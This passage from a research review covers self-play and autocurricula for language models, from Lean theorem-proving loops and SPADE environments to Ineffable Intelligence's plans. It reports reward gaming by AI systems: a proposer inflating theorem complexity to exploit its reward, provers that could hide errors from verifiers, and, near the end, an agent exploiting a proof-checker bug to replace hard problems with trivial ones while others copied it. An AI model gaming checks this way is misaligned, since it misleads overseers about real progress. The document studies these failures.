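The restriction did not make the proposer's answers more reliable. In the first round, 56–81% of them were correct, depending on the version. By the last round the figure had fallen to 32–39%, with or without the restriction. When the solver's answers disagree, the question may be difficult or it may make no sense, and R-Zero's reward is the same in either case. Go does not have this problem because its rules determine the winner from any final position.

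### Self-guided self-play

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined a reliable checker with the fixed goal of proving as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, from grade-school to undergraduate mathematics. The theorems are written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The proposer, the solver and a third role, the guide, all start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, which already had extensive training in writing Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

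1. For every theorem still unproved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each original and new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the original and for clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proves in at most half its attempts, and the proposer trains on its reward.

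The proposer's reward is the usual 1 − s multiplied by the guide's score. It earns nothing for a theorem that the solver never proves or for one among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4, while redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, as it would be for a theorem with a tangled conclusion, the whole score is zero, however hard the theorem is. If the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, the proposer earns 0.75 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 5.25, out of a possible 7.

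When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer learned to game its reward by writing needlessly complex theorems. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions that joined many statements with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and the conclusions became almost ten times as long. Many of these theorems had the difficulty that the reward favours, so the solver had more to train on, but it proved fewer of the original theorems.

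To estimate where progress would end, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

Here C is the number of proofs the solver has attempted, R₀ is the share proved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the number of attempts at which progress is halfway to the ceiling, and B controls how fast the curve rises.

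The self-guided system's fitted ceiling was 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning alone, and it surpassed the lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, it had proved more theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts at each. This comparison strongly favours the smaller model, because by then it had made 1,600 attempts at each theorem, with training in between, and the researchers counted every theorem it had ever proved.

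The evidence on harder theorems is more informative. Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 theorems unproved after 4 million attempts, and the self-guided system proved almost 10% of them by 8 million. This comparison favours the self-guided system, which had twice as many attempts and was tested on theorems selected because the other method had failed to prove them. But it made steady progress on them from the beginning, and it also proved more theorems than the starting model did by repeated sampling without training. These results are evidence that the ceiling found in Absolute Zero does not apply to all self-play.

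Bailey and colleagues then changed parts of the system:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer that does not learn | Worse than without the guide, but better than reinforcement learning alone |
| No guide, and a proposer that does not see the unproved theorems | No better than reinforcement learning alone |
| Solver trained with CISPO, a different learning method | No better than CISPO without a proposer |

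The guide raised the fitted ceiling by 1.6 points, not much more than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fit, though the full system was ahead throughout training. Showing the proposer the unproved theorems seems to have mattered more. Without them, it wrote many difficult theorems that did not help prove the original ones.

The proposer that did not learn became less useful because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that proposer wrote. CISPO caused a different problem by making the solver's attempts too similar. The solver then proved most theorems either every time or never, and the proposer received no reward in either case.

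People also set much of the system's direction. The original theorems came mainly from an existing collection of mathematics problems. The researchers wrote the guide's scoring rules after a long test run in which they checked the generated theorems for flaws. The guide does not learn, but Bailey and colleagues expect it will have to for the system to solve the hardest problems.

### Documents and executable worlds

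Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. The proposer produced useless theorems even though every accepted proof was valid. A productive loop therefore needs a source of worthwhile problems as well as a checker.

SPICE uses a collection of 20,000 real documents as that source. The model reads a passage from one of them and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. It then tries to answer the question without seeing the passage, so as proposer it has information that it lacks as solver. Given a passage about the solar system, an early version of the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. A later version described an alien planet with perfect eclipses and asked for the distance to its star, which requires a calculation with ratios.

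On eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning, SPICE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 35.8 to 44.9. Absolute Zero reached 40.7 and R-Zero 39.5. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. The proposer can take a factual answer from a document, but the question it writes may not lead to that answer.

The reward used by Liu and colleagues is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. When they replaced it with Absolute Zero's reward, the score fell from 44.9 to 40.7. Chae and colleagues made the opposite change, giving Absolute Zero a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate, and its accuracy fell by 2%. The best target difficulty evidently depends on the rest of the system.

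In August 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, went further by having the model write complete training environments as Python programs. Each program sets up a situation, responds to the solver's actions and calculates its reward. For example, the solver might have to run a series of probes to work out a hidden setting. The proposer also writes a hint that helps without giving away the answer, and part of its reward is

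regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it.

In one environment about audio, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. This resembles the regret in PAIRED, the maze-designing system, except that a solver with a hint replaces the second agent. The rest of the proposer's reward is highest when the solver wins 40–60% of the time.

SPADE also gives the proposer passages from real documents and a memory of earlier environments. The table shows the average scores of a 30-billion-parameter model on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning.

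| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Fixed collection of environments built by people | 53.0 |
| Fixed collection of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without memory or training for the proposer | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

Without documents, the proposer once wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The full system's gains support the claim of generality, because the model did not train on any of the test tasks. The model also improved at using software tools when the proposer wrote environments for that purpose. However, the researchers used the same eight tests to choose the best saved version of SPADE, so its average is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new tests.

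SPADE, SPICE and the Lean experiment all did better when the proposer learned than when it stayed fixed. In SPADE, the learning proposer's problems gave better training than a collection the much stronger GPT-5.5 had written in advance. The two setups also differed in other ways, such as the memory, but together the experiments suggest that adapting problems to the solver is useful in itself. This is good evidence that agents learning together set each other new tasks.

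It is weaker evidence that the process can continue indefinitely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their proposer cannot write environments more complex than its base model can express. An environment can also run without errors while rewarding the wrong behaviour, like the faulty games that GameSmith's checks were designed to catch.

### Problems without a checker

Essays, research proposals and political advice have no equivalent of Lean. Developers can use a language model to judge them, but the solver may then learn to raise the judge's scores without improving its work.

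Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Depending on the model, the judges preferred the right answer an average of 36–54% of the time without a written list of criteria and 64–84% of the time with one. But in self-play, someone or something has to write suitable criteria for every task the proposer invents.

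*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that systems use to judge their own progress, from formal checkers such as Lean at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. It reports that systems with higher-ranked signals have demonstrated stronger self-improvement. Even a real checker does not guarantee progress. In one study the survey cites, a model's success rate at programming rose and then collapsed, although tests determined its reward. The survey also notes that a checker cannot choose which problems deserve attention.

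Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that people routinely learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their own solutions imperfectly. They also expect that models can already check mathematics written in ordinary language well enough to replace Lean in a system like theirs.

An imperfect judge may be good enough if its mistakes are random, because they will partly cancel out over many examples. But if it consistently favors longer answers, the solver will learn to write longer answers, and the proposer may learn to choose problems where length is rewarded most. More training would then make the model better at exploiting the judge but not at the task.

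## Ineffable Intelligence and the dispute over learning without human data

David Silver led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In January 2026 he left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised a $1.1 billion seed round in April, the largest ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. In September it added six senior people as cofounders. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, and Oh will run reinforcement learning.

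Investors are funding Ineffable Intelligence's attempt to reach general intelligence without human examples, which will test whether that route can work. AlphaZero also learned without human examples, but only in board games. Ineffable's work will also test multi-agent autocurricula to the extent that its agents learn from each other rather than only from simulated environments.

### What the company plans

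Silver calls the planned system a "superlearner". Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a post by one of the company's investors, describes an agent that would learn everything, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation, through the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it". *The Superlearner*, a post by Index Ventures, another investor, adds that the system should eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go further. Investors have reason to describe the plan at its most ambitious. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had no product in June, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power.

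Sequoia's phrase does not specify what role other agents would play. A world built to teach an agent could be a task generator like XLand's or contain a population of learners like AlphaStar's league. The new staff have experience with both, since Czarnecki also worked on XLand.

The ambition to rediscover language is the best reason to expect other agents in the training world. Words are conventions, so an agent alone in a simulated world might learn to walk, build and perhaps calculate, but it would have little reason to talk. If Index Ventures means the claim about language literally, the training world will need several agents, or people. Agents that invented their own language would not arrive at English, as Cicero's designers recognised, so the superlearner would eventually have to learn a human language from humans, if only so that people could ask it questions.

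### The argument that human data set a limit

Silver and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, made the case for this approach in their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The essay argues that developers have already used most of the best human data, or soon will. It adds that more data of the same kind would not be enough, because existing datasets do not contain theorems that nobody has proved yet.

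Silver and Sutton also object to training on human judgements. If a person rates an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can learn only what the rater already recognises as a good idea. They would rather base the reward on what happens when the plan is tried. An agent that helps someone get fitter, for example, could learn from changes in that person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

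In their account, the game-playing agents of the 2010s discovered their own strategies, but only in simulations with precise rules and rewards. Language models can do far more kinds of task because they learned from human text, but they lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. The essay proposes combining the two strengths. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

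AlphaProof started from human work, so it supports a milder conclusion than the one behind Ineffable's plan. The limits of human data are a reason to go beyond it, but not to leave it out altogether unless early imitation does lasting harm. The evidence on that is mixed. AlphaGo Zero overtook programs that had learned from human games, but AlphaStar was extremely weak when it trained without human games.

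Systems that started from human text have also produced new mathematics. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mainly at Google DeepMind that includes Joel Leibo, list several examples in *From AGI to ASI*. In one, AI constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. Learning from human data therefore does not limit a system to what humans already know, at least in mathematics, where others can check the result.

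These proofs do not rule out a related limit that Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". A system trained on human ideas may be able to recombine them without forming basic concepts of its own. They imagine a model trained on as much text as modern models, but containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. The Navier–Stokes proof is not a counterexample, because people had already framed the question and developed the concepts needed to state it.

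The same argument creates a difficulty for the superlearner. Genewein and colleagues point out that new concepts have to be tested against physical reality, at the speed of real experiments. A simulator calculates its results from physics that its programmers already know or from recorded data. An agent inside it might learn to use that physics better than any engineer, but it could not find out that the physics is wrong. It might also learn things that are true only in the simulator, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they rode on boxes. Even an agent that never sees human data depends on human knowledge, because people design its world and its rewards.

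### How the general systems of 2026 learned

The most general systems of 2026, by contrast, started with human data. According to Genewein and colleagues, developers first pretrain a large network to predict human-generated data, then train it to follow instructions and improve it through reinforcement learning. Over the past year, these later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. They often combine artificial reinforcement learning tasks with carefully selected data. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model gains further ability by reasoning at length and using tools.

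Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a cofounder of Safe Superintelligence, described the reinforcement learning stage of model training in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model may take thousands of steps to reach a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training uses that score to adjust every step. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Sutskever had heard that all the AI companies have teams that produce new training environments. He suspects these teams often take ideas from the tests they want the next model to do well on.

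Sutskever thinks this could help explain why models do better on tests than in practice. He compares a model to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, because the first one's skill depends on so much specialised preparation. He thinks adding more environments may raise test scores without fixing the underlying weakness, which is that models generalise much worse than people. This is a problem for autocurricula too, because they also work by supplying more practice.

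In the recipe Genewein and Sutskever describe, people choose most of the material and design many of the tasks. The resulting models can write, program and prove new theorems, and no agent trained only with co-players has come close to doing this. AI therefore did not need autocurricula among artificial agents to become as general as it has so far.

Autocurricula might still be necessary to supply what the basic recipe lacks. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this recipe is insufficient for human-level general AI. They say it lacks, among other things, the ability to keep learning after training and robust decision-making in interactive environments. They also expect developers to need new sources of data as human text runs out, and they include self-play and multi-agent training among the options. Their report lists autocurricula among several weak forms of self-improvement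 that are arguably already under way.

The success of pretraining also leaves open whether autocurricula could be sufficient, since nobody has tried them without human data on a comparable scale. If Ineffable trained a single agent to general intelligence in generated worlds, the result would support Silver and Sutton's argument about experience but suggest that co-players are dispensable. If the same worlds produced general skills only when they contained other learners, that would be much stronger evidence for autocurricula. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the cause might be the worlds, the rewards, the learning algorithm or the budget.

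The budget needed may fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year as hardware and algorithms improve. At that rate, a training run that would cost $1 trillion today would cost about $1 billion in five years, close to what Ineffable raised in April. But the estimate is for running existing kinds of model, and most of the saving comes from better algorithms, which may not carry over to a new method. Hardware alone improves about 1.5-fold a year, so the same reduction would take 17 years. Nobody knows what the training needed would cost today, and the comparison with natural evolution suggests that it could be far more than $1 trillion.

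### Text as the record of many minds

A defender of autocurricula can reply that pretraining still depends on social learning, because human text is a product of it. Scientists write papers to answer rivals, correct earlier mistakes and persuade sceptical readers. A model that learns calculus from a textbook benefits from centuries of this work without repeating it. Leibo and colleagues suggested in 2019 that long cultural memory allowed human innovations to accumulate, and text is a large part of that memory.

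Genewein and colleagues similarly attribute more of the recent growth in human cognitive ability to culture than to genetic change, because people can reuse each other's books, tools and theories. They count the division of labour as a separate cause. For example, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, even if he had every relevant book.

This reply is persuasive about what pretraining shows. A machine can skip the social process by reading its results, but that does not mean the results could have appeared without the process. The reply supports artificial autocurricula only indirectly, because the people who wrote the text had bodies, lived in a physical world and inherited brains shaped by evolution. They also wrote down a great deal they learned from nature rather than from each other. A population of programs might lack whatever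 made human culture productive.

The reply also shows how much a superlearner would have to discover without human data. Language and mathematics took many people thousands of years to develop, and no person working alone from birth would rediscover them. A program can run faster than a person and keep everything it learns, but it would still have to reproduce the work of a civilisation. If human history is any guide, it would learn better alongside other agents.

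### Sutskever on self-play

In the same interview, Sutskever said self-play had interested him because it could create models with computation alone, which would be valuable if data are the main bottleneck. But he called its older form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow". In his view, it develops skill at negotiation, conflict and strategy, and certain social skills, and is useful to developers who want those abilities.

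Sutskever did not cite experiments for this judgement, but the results from Go, StarCraft II and hide-and-seek fit it fairly well. The small language models that improved at mathematics after playing games against themselves are a partial exception. His list is too generous in one respect, because self-play taught language models to demand every coin in Trust-and-Split and taught Overcooked agents habits that got in people's way.

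Sutskever thinks self-play is now used in related methods, such as debate, prover-verifier systems and language models that act as judges with an incentive to find mistakes in another model's work. In a prover-verifier system, one model might write a proof and the other look for errors. If both learn, a better verifier forces the prover to write better proofs, so the pair produces an autocurriculum. Such methods could apply much more broadly than a board game, because the models can examine arguments on any subject. But a prover may also learn to write errors that the verifier misses, an exploitative skill like that of the Go attackers.

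He also believes that competition could make models more varied. He attributes the similarity between current models to pretraining on the same data. When several agents working on a problem can see each other's approaches, an agent has reason to try something different if the obvious approach is already taken. This requires a reward that favours being different, because agents trained together with one shared reward tend to converge on the same conventions.

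### Working together and training each other

Google DeepMind's recent work gives groups of agents a large role, mainly as workers. Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from human-level general AI to superintelligence, which they define informally as a system more capable than large human organisations. Developers could scale up existing methods, find new ones, coordinate many agents, or use AI to improve AI. Coordinated general agents might form a fully automated corporation or trade services in a market, and solve problems that none could solve alone. Copies of one agent could also exchange information much faster than people can, so a large group might need fewer layers of management.

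The agents on this path are generally intelligent from the start, so coordination does not explain how to build such agents. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) go further and suggest that general AI may come from societies of agents that can together do more than any single model. Like Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, they draw on major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture.

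In an autocurriculum, agents train each other, so their policies change. Agents can also achieve a great deal by dividing up a task, which doesn't require them to train each other, and their parameters can stay the same throughout. Virani (2026), in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, reports an impressive case of agents working together, in which OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem and had an answer after 88 hours.

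Having many agents can help even if none of them improves, just as a single model is more likely to solve a problem at least once if it has more attempts. But if the agents are copies with the same misconception, they may all fail.

Genewein and colleagues write that today's groups of models often gain from parallel work of this kind rather than from specialisation. The "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, and it is an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working together. Training agents against each other is one way to create real differences between them, as AlphaStar's exploiters showed.

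Developers can also train the next model on the best proofs, programs and ideas that a group of agents has produced, so that each generation can begin with what the last one learned. Genewein and colleagues compare this to the way AlphaZero learned from its own search. It would give artificial agents something like the cultural memory in the 2019 argument. Developers would need a good way to select what to keep, because models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse.

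Alex Imas, who studies the economics of general AI at Google DeepMind, distinguishes agents' competence at individual skills from coordination, their ability to work together. He argues that the largest economic changes may come from coordination, which most benchmarks do not yet measure.

Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues that shows why it matters what agents learn from each other. A group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. News of the trick spread quickly, and others used it on more unsolved problems. Some agents instead exposed the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Like the herders who wanted to protect their pasture, they needed a way to enforce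 the rules. The researchers believe the whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters.
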